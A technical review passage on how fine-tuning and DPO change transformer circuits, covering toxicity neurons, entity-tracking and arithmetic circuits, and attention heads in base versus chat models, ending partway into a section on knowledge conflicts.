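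Ruscio and Thompson also intervened on what tuned models write. They built a direction from the output vectors of target words, such as capital cities, and halved the component along it in every attention and MLP output matrix. The log-probability of the targets fell by 3.01 and 3.43 nats in two base models, and by 1.94 to 2.81 in six of eight tuned ones. So most tuned models still depend on writing along these directions. This is weak evidence that any given circuit survives, because every model that can output "Paris" has to write something that its output layer converts into "Paris", whichever components do it. The intervention had no effect on OLMo-2-7B after DPO, and the study doesn't explain why.

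### Similarity on the inputs a head receives

Comparing the reading and writing weights of individual heads would give more direct evidence about circuits. The plain cosine between two matrices is a poor measure for this because it treats all directions in the residual stream as equally important, when the model uses some far more than others.

Suppose a head's OV weights pass on direction A with strength 1 and direction B with strength 10, and tuning changes the strength for A to −1. The cosine between the old and new weights is $(-1 + 100)/101$, or 0.98, which suggests that tuning barely changed the head. But suppose real inputs vary by 10 units along A and by only 0.1 along B. Multiplying each strength by this variation gives 10 and 1 before tuning and −10 and 1 after, so the weighted cosine is −0.98. On real text, the head now does nearly the opposite of what it did before. If tuning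 had reversed B instead, the unweighted cosine would have been −0.98, but the head would have behaved almost as before on real text.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a correction of this kind. They collect the vectors that enter a layer, find the main axes along which these vary, and scale the head's OV matrix by the amount of variation along each axis before computing any similarity. They also compare the result with random matrices scaled the same way. This baseline is necessary because inputs that vary along only a few axes make even unrelated matrices look alike. They compare different heads within one small model, but the method would also work for comparing a base model with its chat version.

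None of these studies compares QK and OV changes head by head. Wang averages over whole layers, and Ruscio and Thompson average over layers and matrices. Altaf comes closest by listing stable rank for each type of matrix. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the instruction-tuning updates to query and key weights were about eight times as concentrated as noise, and the updates to value weights were about twice as concentrated. But training on Wikipedia or code gave nearly the same figures, and in the second model, SmolLM2-360M, the updates to value weights were as concentrated as the others.

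A head-by-head comparison would have to use the combined matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, because many different pairs of value and output matrices produce the same $W_{OV}$ and therefore the same behaviour. It would also have to weight these matrices with input directions from suitable text. Wikipedia articles contain no chat markers, so if they supply the weighting, a head that tuning gates off in response to those markers could look unchanged. The choice of text also affects the coarser measurements. Ruscio and Thompson's score for the query and key weights of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was 3.36 with input directions from Wikipedia, and 4.01 and 4.21 with directions from two collections of instructions.

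## Toxicity neurons before and after preference tuning

Comparing weights shows whether tuning changed a neuron, but not whether the neuron still fires. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, measured both for the neurons that lead a model to produce insults and swear words. They concluded that preference tuning bypasses capabilities learned in pretraining rather than removing them, and the idea of bypassed capabilities comes from this paper. The first version, from January 2024, covered only GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. A later version added Llama 2-7B.

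### How a probe finds toxic neurons

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. Lee and colleagues trained one to predict whether an online comment was toxic, using a public collection of 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They ran each comment through GPT-2 and gave the probe the final layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens. They held back a tenth of the comments for testing, and the probe classified 94% of those correctly.

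Training the probe produces a weight vector with the same 1,024 dimensions as the residual stream, so the vector defines a direction in the stream. The further a state lies along that direction, the more likely the text is to be toxic. Each neuron's value vector is also a direction in the stream, so Lee and colleagues could compare every value vector in GPT-2 with the probe's weight vector and pick out the 128 with the highest cosine similarity.

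They then checked which tokens each of these vectors makes more likely. The value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, one of the most toxic, promotes several swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others are more specialised. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward".

Lee and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction, which separates toxic from harmless comments, also plays a part in producing toxic text. They had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, and scored the continuations' toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic tool, the Perspective API. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer's residual stream during generation lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 instead lowered it to 0.305. Both directions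 therefore affect the output. The test is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because subtracting a direction at the final layer removes it no matter which components wrote it.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues used DPO to tune GPT-2 on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and they produced the rejected one by steering GPT-2 towards toxic text with the probe they had already trained. They made 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,700. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

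Preference tuning barely changed the model's weights. Every parameter in the tuned model, from the token embeddings to the attention heads and MLP blocks, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a change of about 14% of a vector's length, but the average norm difference was also less than 0.00001 everywhere except in the output layer. The key and value vectors of the toxic neurons changed as little as the other weights, yet these neurons fired less on the 1,199 prompts than they had before tuning.

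If a neuron's key is the same and its activation has dropped, its input must have changed. Lee and colleagues define the region where a neuron fires as all the residual stream states $x$ for which $f(x \cdot k_i) > 0$. For each prompt, they compared the states that reach layer 19 before and after DPO. DPO had shifted them in a consistent direction, away from the region where neuron 770 fires.

Small changes across layers can add up to such a shift. Suppose the input to a toxic neuron matches its key with a strength of 1.0, so the neuron fires. DPO then adjusts ten earlier layers so that each moves the input by 0.12 against the key. Contributions to the residual stream add up, so the total shift is 1.2 and the match falls to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. A ReLU neuron would now output zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, so the activation falls from 0.84 to −0.08. The neuron is almost inactive,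 although its key and value vectors are unchanged.

The ten earlier layers have barely changed either. Suppose the key has length 1 and each layer normally writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 0.12 in the direction opposite the key leaves a cosine of 0.9992 between the layer's old and new outputs, so the change would be easy to miss when looking at one layer at a time.

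GPT-2 spreads the shift even more thinly than this, over thousands of neurons within each layer. Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved opposite to the shift, towards the toxic region. They still produce the shift because the activation function, GELU, gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the sign of whatever the neuron writes. If 4,000 inactive neurons in a layer each have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves just 0.0003 towards the toxic neuron's key, the layer as a whole pushes 0.12 in the opposite direction.

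Tuning can change inactive GELU neurons because they still get a small gradient, unlike inactive ReLU neurons, whose gradient is zero. In GPT-2, DPO produced its change through exactly these inactive GELU neurons.

Llama 2-7B achieved the same result by another route. Its MLP blocks use gated linear units, in which the activation of neuron $i$ is a product of two factors:

$$m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)\,(x \cdot w_i)$$

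The first factor gates the second. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and the cosine similarity between each parameter before and after tuning was again above 0.99. Both factors became smaller for the most toxic neurons, but Lee and colleagues did not find the opposing shifts in earlier layers that they had seen in GPT-2.

Lee and colleagues also restored the toxic behaviour without retraining, completely in GPT-2 but only partly in Llama 2. This rules out deletion in GPT-2 and shows that at least part of the mechanism survived in Llama 2. It doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by silencing these neurons, because they might have fallen silent as a side effect while other changes caused most of the reduction.

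### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested that missing step in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which was co-authored by Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study. They ran DPO on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, using preference pairs made with the earlier study's procedure. For each model, they trained a new probe and labeled the 256 MLP neurons closest to it as toxic, which is 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 0.06% in Llama-3.1-8B.

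They then patched the base model by fixing each toxic neuron's activation at its average in the DPO-tuned model, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how toxic the continuations were. If DPO works by silencing toxic neurons, the patched base model should be almost as harmless as the tuned one.

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced only part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, the patch lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the fall. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. These scores come from Detoxify, a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used, so they aren't comparable with theirs. A stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if its value vector promotes recognisably toxic words, left 59 neurons in GPT-2 Medium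 and between 3 and 14 in the others. Patching these accounted for 20% of the fall in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in each of the larger models.

The share depends on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop version of the same study, ablated the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. In both versions, most of the reduction must come from something other than these neurons.

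### Which other neurons contribute

DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLP blocks. Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron wrote along the toxicity probe's direction before and after tuning. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons wrote less in that direction after DPO, and the rest wrote more. Toxicity fell because the total decrease was slightly larger than the total increase.

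The neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, based on whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative. A negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's output, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add to it.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What the neuron wrote before DPO | What DPO did |
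|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | toxicity | lowered the activation, so it writes less toxicity |
| away from toxicity | negative | toxicity | raised the activation, so it writes less toxicity |
| towards toxicity | negative | the opposite of toxicity | lowered the activation, so it writes more of the opposite |
| away from toxicity | positive | the opposite of toxicity | raised the activation, so it writes more of the opposite |

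The explanation by Lee and colleagues covers only the group in the top row. In GPT-2 Medium, that group makes up 6.9% of the neurons that wrote less toxicity, because 87% of the model's MLP neurons have a negative average activation. In the three newer models, it makes up between 25% and 30%.

These groups are a way of sorting the changes, not four separate circuits. Two signs give four combinations, so every neuron that wrote less toxicity must fall into one of them. In the three newer models, which use gated linear units, the sign of a value vector is arbitrary. Multiplying both $w_i$ and $v_i$ by −1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged but moves the neuron from the first row of the table to the second, or from the third to the fourth. The group sizes fit this symmetry. In Mistral-7B, the two groups that used to write toxicity make up 29.7% and 29.8% of the total, and the other two make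 up 20.3% and 20.2%. What a neuron wrote before DPO is therefore a more meaningful distinction than the sign of its value vector.

Yang and colleagues tested the groups by patching them into the base model one after another, again using the average activations after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

| Neurons patched in the base model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
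|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| The 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also away from toxicity, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also towards toxicity, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Also away from toxicity, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| None, but after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

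Patching all four groups of neurons reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 94% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, it lowered toxicity more than DPO did. This can happen because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity.

The patch's effect on toxicity depends on the direction of the activation shifts. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO, the toxicity scores rose in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium. This is evidence that the patch doesn't lower toxicity simply by holding hundreds of thousands of activations constant, which stops the neurons from responding to the prompt. Holding the activations constant did, however, reduce the word overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text by 5 to 12% when all four groups were patched.

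The order of the rows also affects how much each group seems to contribute. In Mistral-7B, patching the first group lowered the score by only 0.005, and adding its mirror image lowered it by another 0.195. Two groups of the same size and role shouldn't differ that much. A likely reason is that the models always output the most probable token, so reducing a swear word's lead over the runner-up doesn't change the output until the lead is gone.

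The same reasoning applies to the 256 toxic neurons. Patching them alone tests whether silencing them is sufficient to make the model harmless, and the shares of 2.5 to 24% show that it isn't. To test how much DPO depends on silencing them, one would have to restore their old activations in the tuned model and measure how much toxicity returns. The shares could therefore understate these neurons' part in the combined effect.

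Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without tuning by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons in each base model by 1%, lowering or raising each one depending on the direction of its value vector. Toxicity scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.216 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.125 in Mistral-7B, at least as low as after DPO in every model. So very small changes are enough to match DPO if they cover about half the neurons and all shift the output in the same direction.

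DPO's own activation shifts are much less orderly. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and the alignment of its value vector with the probe (coefficients between 0.001 and 0.004). Most of DPO's activation changes are apparently unrelated to toxicity, and what reduces toxicity is a slight bias within that noise. This fits Altaf's finding that DPO updates look much the same when half of the preferences are swapped.

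### Whether a spread-out effect is still gating

The patching results support gating over deletion. Changing only the neurons' activations, while keeping their value vectors from the base model, reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect. The tuned models' value vectors also had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so there is no sign that DPO erased what the toxic neurons write.

Unlike the gating of the "Paris" head, where one change in attention turned one component down, the gating in these models has no single switch. Some of the effect comes from DPO strengthening neurons that write against toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the two groups of neurons that wrote toxicity before tuning achieved only 12% of DPO's effect, and most of the rest came after Yang and colleagues added the groups that write against it. The order of patching exaggerates this difference, but part of the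 toxic signal probably still flows in the tuned model, and other neurons outweigh it. In GPT-2 Medium, patching the two groups that wrote toxicity before tuning achieved 98% of the effect.

The neurons that oppose toxicity more strongly after DPO already pushed against it in the base model, and DPO only changed how strongly. This could be called mild rewiring, since neurons that mattered little before now help determine the output, but "gating by many small changes of gain" describes the result better than either "bypass" or "rewiring". A researcher who checks only whether the known toxic neurons have become less active will therefore miss most of what tuning did.

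Yang and colleagues infer that the toxic capability is only thinly masked, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring it back. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. If a random disturbance affects the toxic and opposing neurons equally, the effects could cancel, as most of DPO's own shifts do.

### Other models and the limits of toxicity as a test case

The largest model in either study has 8 billion parameters, and both studies deal with a single behaviour. Yang and colleagues expect to find the same four groups wherever DPO trains a model on a two-way contrast, such as biased versus unbiased text, but they leave testing this to future work.

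Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, offer some indirect evidence from a newer model, the base version of Gemma-3-1B. When a text classifier chose the preferred answers for DPO, training lowered the share of toxic responses from 23% to 11%. They then trained new probes on the tuned model's activations to tell its toxic responses from its harmless ones. These probes had a 77% chance of scoring a random toxic response above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. When a probe chose the preferred answers instead of the classifier, new probes reached 93%, and when ten probes chose together, new probes reached 99%.

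Information about toxicity was therefore still present in the tuned model's activations. But the probe doesn't show which neurons produce toxic text or whether DPO silenced them. The results also come from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

Wehner and Fritz chose a base model because the instruction-tuned version of Gemma hardly produces any toxic text. The other two studies also applied DPO directly to base models. The results therefore cover only one stage of training, with no prior instruction tuning and no chat markers in the prompts. A released chat model has gone through more training on more varied data, which could have changed the toxic neurons further.

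The training data also make a simple result more likely. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to identify the toxic neurons and to generate the toxic half of the training pairs. DPO therefore trained the model to avoid text that moves it along the probe's direction, so it isn't surprising that neurons along that direction respond. Pairs that people had written and judged might involve other neurons.

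Toxicity doesn't correspond to a single direction either. Yang and colleagues split the toxic value vectors of GPT-2 Medium into three main directions, roughly corresponding to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. After DPO, a similar share of neurons contributed less toxicity along one direction and more along another. The division into four groups only works because one probe reduces toxicity along all these directions to a single number.

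The most important limit of this evidence is that producing toxic text takes very little computation. A model only needs to score a swear word above its alternatives, and a single value vector can help raise that score. Tuning could hardly remove the ability to output a word that is still in the vocabulary. Toxicity is closer to a tendency than to a skill, so its survival is weak evidence about abilities such as arithmetic, which need several components to work in sequence and could fail if any one of them were damaged.

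Lee and colleagues ended by asking whether developers could eliminate the toxic regions instead of bypassing them. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a preference tuning method with that aim. A method that erased the toxic value vectors would be a useful comparison, because it would show what results the same tests give after deletion.

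## Task circuits before and after fine-tuning: entity tracking and arithmetic

Working out which object is in which box, a skill researchers call entity tracking, takes several groups of attention heads acting in sequence. It is therefore a better test of whether tuning preserves a skill than producing swear words is. In February 2024, Prakash and colleagues published the first detailed comparison of the circuit for this skill in a base model and in models fine-tuned from it.

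Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes in the form "The apple is in Box F, the map is in Box Q" and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. The list names each object before its box, but the unfinished sentence names the box first, so a model can't find an earlier copy of that sentence and continue it. No objects move between boxes, so the task only requires lookup and is simpler than the name "entity tracking" suggests.

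### The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in the base model Llama-7B by path patching on 300 prompts. They paired each prompt with a second one that had different boxes, objects and question. They then patched each path with its value from the second prompt and scored it by the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

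If patching lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The search ran backwards from the output. It began with the heads that affect the output most directly, continued with the heads that affect those heads, and so on. On a question about Box F, the resulting four groups act in this order:

1. Five structure readers act at the "F" in the list and gather information from the phrase around it.
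2. Twenty position detectors act at the "F" in the question and read what the structure readers wrote.
3. Seven position transmitters carry the information to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty value fetchers, also at the last token, use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output.

The position transmitters feed into the queries of the value fetchers, so they influence where the value fetchers read.

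To find out what information the heads carry, the researchers ran the model on a prompt whose answer was the third object in the list, then copied the outputs of some heads into a run on a different prompt, whose answer was the first object. When they copied the outputs of position detectors or transmitters, the model tended to name the third object of the new prompt. These heads therefore carry the object's place in the list rather than the box's letter or the object itself. About 70% of the heads in the two groups carried this information. The function of the structure readers remains unclear.

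Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. With all other heads mean-ablated and all MLP blocks intact, Llama-7B kept its full accuracy of 0.66. But the circuit is incomplete. Without the value fetchers, the circuit alone scored 0 while the whole model still scored 0.19, so heads outside the circuit can do some of the same work, perhaps as backups.

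### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and ablated the other heads. Vicuna-7B is a chat model trained on user-shared conversations. Goat-7B learned arithmetic through low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapters. FLoat-7B learned from the same arithmetic data, but with all its weights trained. The last column of the table uses a larger circuit that the researchers later found in Goat-7B.

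| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness of the 72 heads | Accuracy, Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

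Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 0.01, so tuning didn't delete the circuit. In Goat, the original 72 heads alone did better than the whole base model, which means arithmetic training improved their output. They account for 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat gained, and the rest requires other heads.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups. They concluded that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. But they had started these searches with 200 heads instead of 90, so part of the increase comes from the larger starting number they chose.

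The last column of the table also suggests that many of the added heads were useful before tuning. Llama-7B scored 0.77 with only Goat's 175 heads active, 11 points more than with all its heads. The other heads must have been lowering the base model's accuracy, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of them work against the right answer. Ablating the same heads in Goat lowers accuracy by a point, so they no longer do harm there. Arithmetic training may have helped partly by reducing this interference, which would be a form of gating. Vicuna still has the interference, since it gains 9 points from the ablation.

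Goat's and FLoat's circuits each include only 54 of the 72 heads in the base model's circuit. Most of the missing heads are value fetchers, with each circuit lacking 13 of the original 40. The published lists of heads suggest that these gaps are noise rather than heads that tuning removed from the circuit. Goat and FLoat learned from the same data, yet only 5 of the 40 value fetchers are missing from both circuits, and about 4 would be if each circuit had lost 13 at random. One of the heads missing only from FLoat's circuit is head 3 of layer 21, the researchers' own example of a value fetcher.

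### Which step improved

To find out why Goat and FLoat do better, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompt, saved the outputs of one group of heads in Goat, and used them to replace the outputs of the same heads in Llama. They did the same with FLoat. If Llama's accuracy rises, the patched outputs contain something that Llama's own heads don't provide.

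Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters gave a smaller but still substantial improvement. The rest of Llama can evidently still use the output of Goat's heads, even though the fine-tuned models could have encoded positions and objects in a way that the base model can't use.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the handling of positional information, which helps the value fetchers attend to the right object. The result for the value fetchers doesn't by itself show where the improvement began, because they come last in the circuit and their outputs in Goat already include the benefit of any earlier improvement. Even if tuning had changed only the position transmitters, patching the value fetchers would recover the full gain. The effect of patching the transmitters is better evidence that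 an earlier step improved.

Patching a head's whole output also mixes where the head attends with what it writes. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) separates the two by patching attention patterns alone. The experiments use GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the answer is "Rebecca". In the known circuit for this task, name mover heads copy the right name, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one.

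After three passes through a training set of such sentences, the right name's lead over the wrong one had grown from about 3.5 logits to 11.6, and after a hundred passes it was 26.8. Most of this lead came from the original heads. Heads new to the circuit contributed only 2.2 logits after three passes and 0.4 after a hundred. Attention to the wrong name fell sharply in one of the main name movers. The original model's heads performed their existing functions better when Chhabra and colleagues gave them the fine-tuned model's attention patterns, so at least part of the gain came from changes in where the heads attended.

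Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model to end the sentences with a random name. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and the researchers traced this apparent deletion to the S-inhibition heads earlier in the circuit. A few passes of retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

### How much this says about chat tuning

Vicuna is the only chat model in the study by Prakash and colleagues, and its accuracy differs from the base model's by one point, or about 5 of the 500 test prompts, so there is almost no change in behaviour to explain. The circuit's faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna is good evidence that chat tuning left it intact, but it can't show how chat tuning changes a circuit in cases where behaviour does change. The test prompts were also plain text, so a gate that responds to chat markers would have stayed open and gone undetected. All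 the evidence for an enhanced mechanism comes from models trained on arithmetic.

The gain from arithmetic training is narrow. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama-7B and FLoat on the original version of the box task, which names the box first and then describes objects being moved, added and removed. For boxes whose contents never changed, accuracy fell from 97.9% in the base model to 89.3% in FLoat. For boxes whose contents did change, it rose from 4.3% to 5.9%, and neither model beat a baseline that picks at random from the objects mentioned with the box. So arithmetic training improved lookup in one prompt format but didn't produce a general ability to track changes. The comparison of circuits still holds for that format.

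Kim and colleagues also compared larger sets of models and found that chat tuning improved base models slightly, and improved models already given extra training on code inconsistently. Some of these pairs would make better test cases than Llama and Vicuna, because chat tuning did change what the model could do.

### Changing edges in arithmetic circuits

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks on which the base model already did well, where they argue fine-tuning can do little except strengthen what is already there. They therefore trained models on five kinds of mathematical problem that the base models mostly got wrong: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. When they trained all the weights, accuracy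 rose from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 92% on sequences, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples.

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, and the researchers repeated the addition and subtraction task on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. At each checkpoint during training, they scored every connection with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% as the circuit. These circuits reproduced more than 70% of the model's behaviour on every task, both before and after training. To measure change, they averaged over the steps from one checkpoint to the next:

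$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N} \times 100\%$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit in step $k$, $n$ is the number of steps, and $N$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit. The rate for edges was two to three times that for nodes. Edges changed more than nodes in all three models, both when the researchers trained all the weights and when they trained only adapters. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and both node and edge changes became rarer as training went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between components.

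Part of the difference between the two rates comes from how they are measured. A node stays in this kind of circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and training replaces 19 of them, that counts as 19 edges lost and 19 gained, but no nodes lost or gained. In Pythia-1.4B, the top 5% amounts to thousands of edges among only about 400 heads and MLP blocks, so most nodes have many edges that could keep them in the circuit.

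The fixed cut-off is also a problem because edges that training strengthens can push others out of the top 5%, even if those others still carry exactly the same signal. An edge's score also depends on how sensitive the output is to it, so it can fall because of changes elsewhere in the network. And because the formula adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints, an edge near the cut-off that drops out and comes back counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same as the first.

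Still, the edge changes help locate the layers where training can improve the model most. Wang and colleagues used them to choose five layers that would get larger adapters. On sums up to 300, this raised accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked the five layers at random. The advantage was much smaller on multiplication and division, at 96.0% against 95.5%. These results don't show that the model stopped using its old connections.

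### Whether the two results conflict

The studies by Prakash and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues measured different things, so both results could be true of the same model. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old heads can still do the task. They ablated only heads and left every connection among the 72 remaining heads in place, so the test would give a high score even if tuning had completely changed which of those connections matter. Wang and colleagues measured which connections rank highest, and never tested whether the old circuit still works in the trained model. They present their result as a contrast with the earlier one, and Pandere and colleagues, whose study of knowledge conflicts builds on both, also treat the two results as different answers.

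Whether a circuit counts as preserved can depend on the measure. The circuits of Llama-7B and Goat share 54 of the 193 heads found in either one, a Jaccard overlap of 0.28, and Pandere and colleagues count anything below 0.3 as rewiring. By that threshold, the best-known evidence for preserved circuits would count as evidence for rewiring. The threshold doesn't suit circuits of such different sizes, though, since the overlap would be only 0.41 even if Goat's circuit contained every head in Llama's.

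The training also differed. Goat was not trained on the box task, which its base model already got right two times in three. Wang and colleagues trained models on the same task they tested, and those models mostly got it wrong beforehand. A base model that gets 84% of number sequences wrong may not have had a working circuit to preserve, and learning to solve them could easily require new connections. Chat tuning is probably closer to Goat's case for skills the base model already has, and closer to Wang and colleagues' case for behaviour it never showed.

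Edge counts from other studies vary too much to settle the matter. *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, a 2026 paper on "us versus them" bias, measured how many of the top 300 edges survive training on Shakespeare. For prompts about the model's own group, 92% survived in GPT-2 Small and 2% in Llama-2. After training on a different dataset, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for these prompts alone, but 84% when the researchers combined them with prompts about the other group. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), base and chat models shared 64 to 66% of their top edges, while two versions of a prompt in one unchanged model shared 66 to 71%. Tuning is therefore not needed to explain most of the apparent change.

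Reinforcement learning may affect edges differently from DPO. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites work that found stronger and more evenly spread edge activity after online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. The same work found weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO. This difference is in how strongly the model uses its connections, which is compatible with either gating or rewiring.

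### A rephrasing circuit in Llama-3.1-8B

An informal analysis on an online forum examined a case where chat tuning clearly changed behaviour. It compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a request to rephrase the adjectives in a sentence about a quick fox. After "Rephrased sentence: The", the chat model's logit for "swift" was on average 7.37 higher than its logit for "quick", while the base model's logit for "quick" was 1.02 higher than its logit for "swift".

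Much of the difference came from two heads in layer 30. Head 31 suppresses the word it attends to, which helps the model avoid repetition. Its attention to "quick" rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.85 in the chat model. Head 29 promotes "quick" and its synonyms, and its attention to "quick" fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

This looks like gating through attention. If tuning had increased head 31's attention to the relevant word without changing what the head writes from it, the head's effect should grow roughly in proportion to its attention, by a factor of 2.3. Its direct contribution to the preference for "swift" grew from 2.13 to 5.7 logits, a factor of 2.7, so most of the increase fits this explanation. A direct test would apply the chat model's attention pattern to the base model's head while keeping the base model's value vectors, as Chhabra and colleagues did in GPT-2.

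Putting head 31's output from the chat model into the base model closed only about 20% of the gap, and no other single head closed more than 6%. Patching the value vectors of four heads in layer 13, which share one value matrix, closed about 10%. So tuning seems to have changed what some heads pass on as well as where others attend.

All these numbers come from one sentence structure and one position in the text, and the prompts had no chat markers. The model might use other heads for a different sentence, and the same two heads might behave differently in an ordinary conversation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a circuit depends on the sampled inputs and the method as well as on the model, and researchers seldom report how uncertain it is. The rephrasing result suggests a good hypothesis about how chat tuning can strengthen an existing head,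 but it would need testing on many more sentences and tasks before anyone could treat it as a general finding.

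## Attention heads in base and chat models: knowledge conflict, sycophancy and anchoring

Some prompts conflict with what a model learned in pretraining. They may contain a false statement, a user's mistaken opinion or an irrelevant number that pulls an estimate up or down. Chat tuning often changes how models respond to such prompts, so these prompts are better test cases than entity tracking in Vicuna, where behaviour hardly changed.

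### False statements in the prompt

Pandere and colleagues tested base and chat versions of three models on prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can continue with "basketball", which follows the prompt, or with "soccer", which follows its memory. A second version of each prompt expanded the same false claim into a short passage with invented evidence, such as Messi joining the NBA.

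The prompts cover only facts for which both answers are a single token, which leaves 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most are about athletes, and the rest are about official languages, company headquarters and capital cities. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, chat | Passage, base | Passage, chat |
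|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

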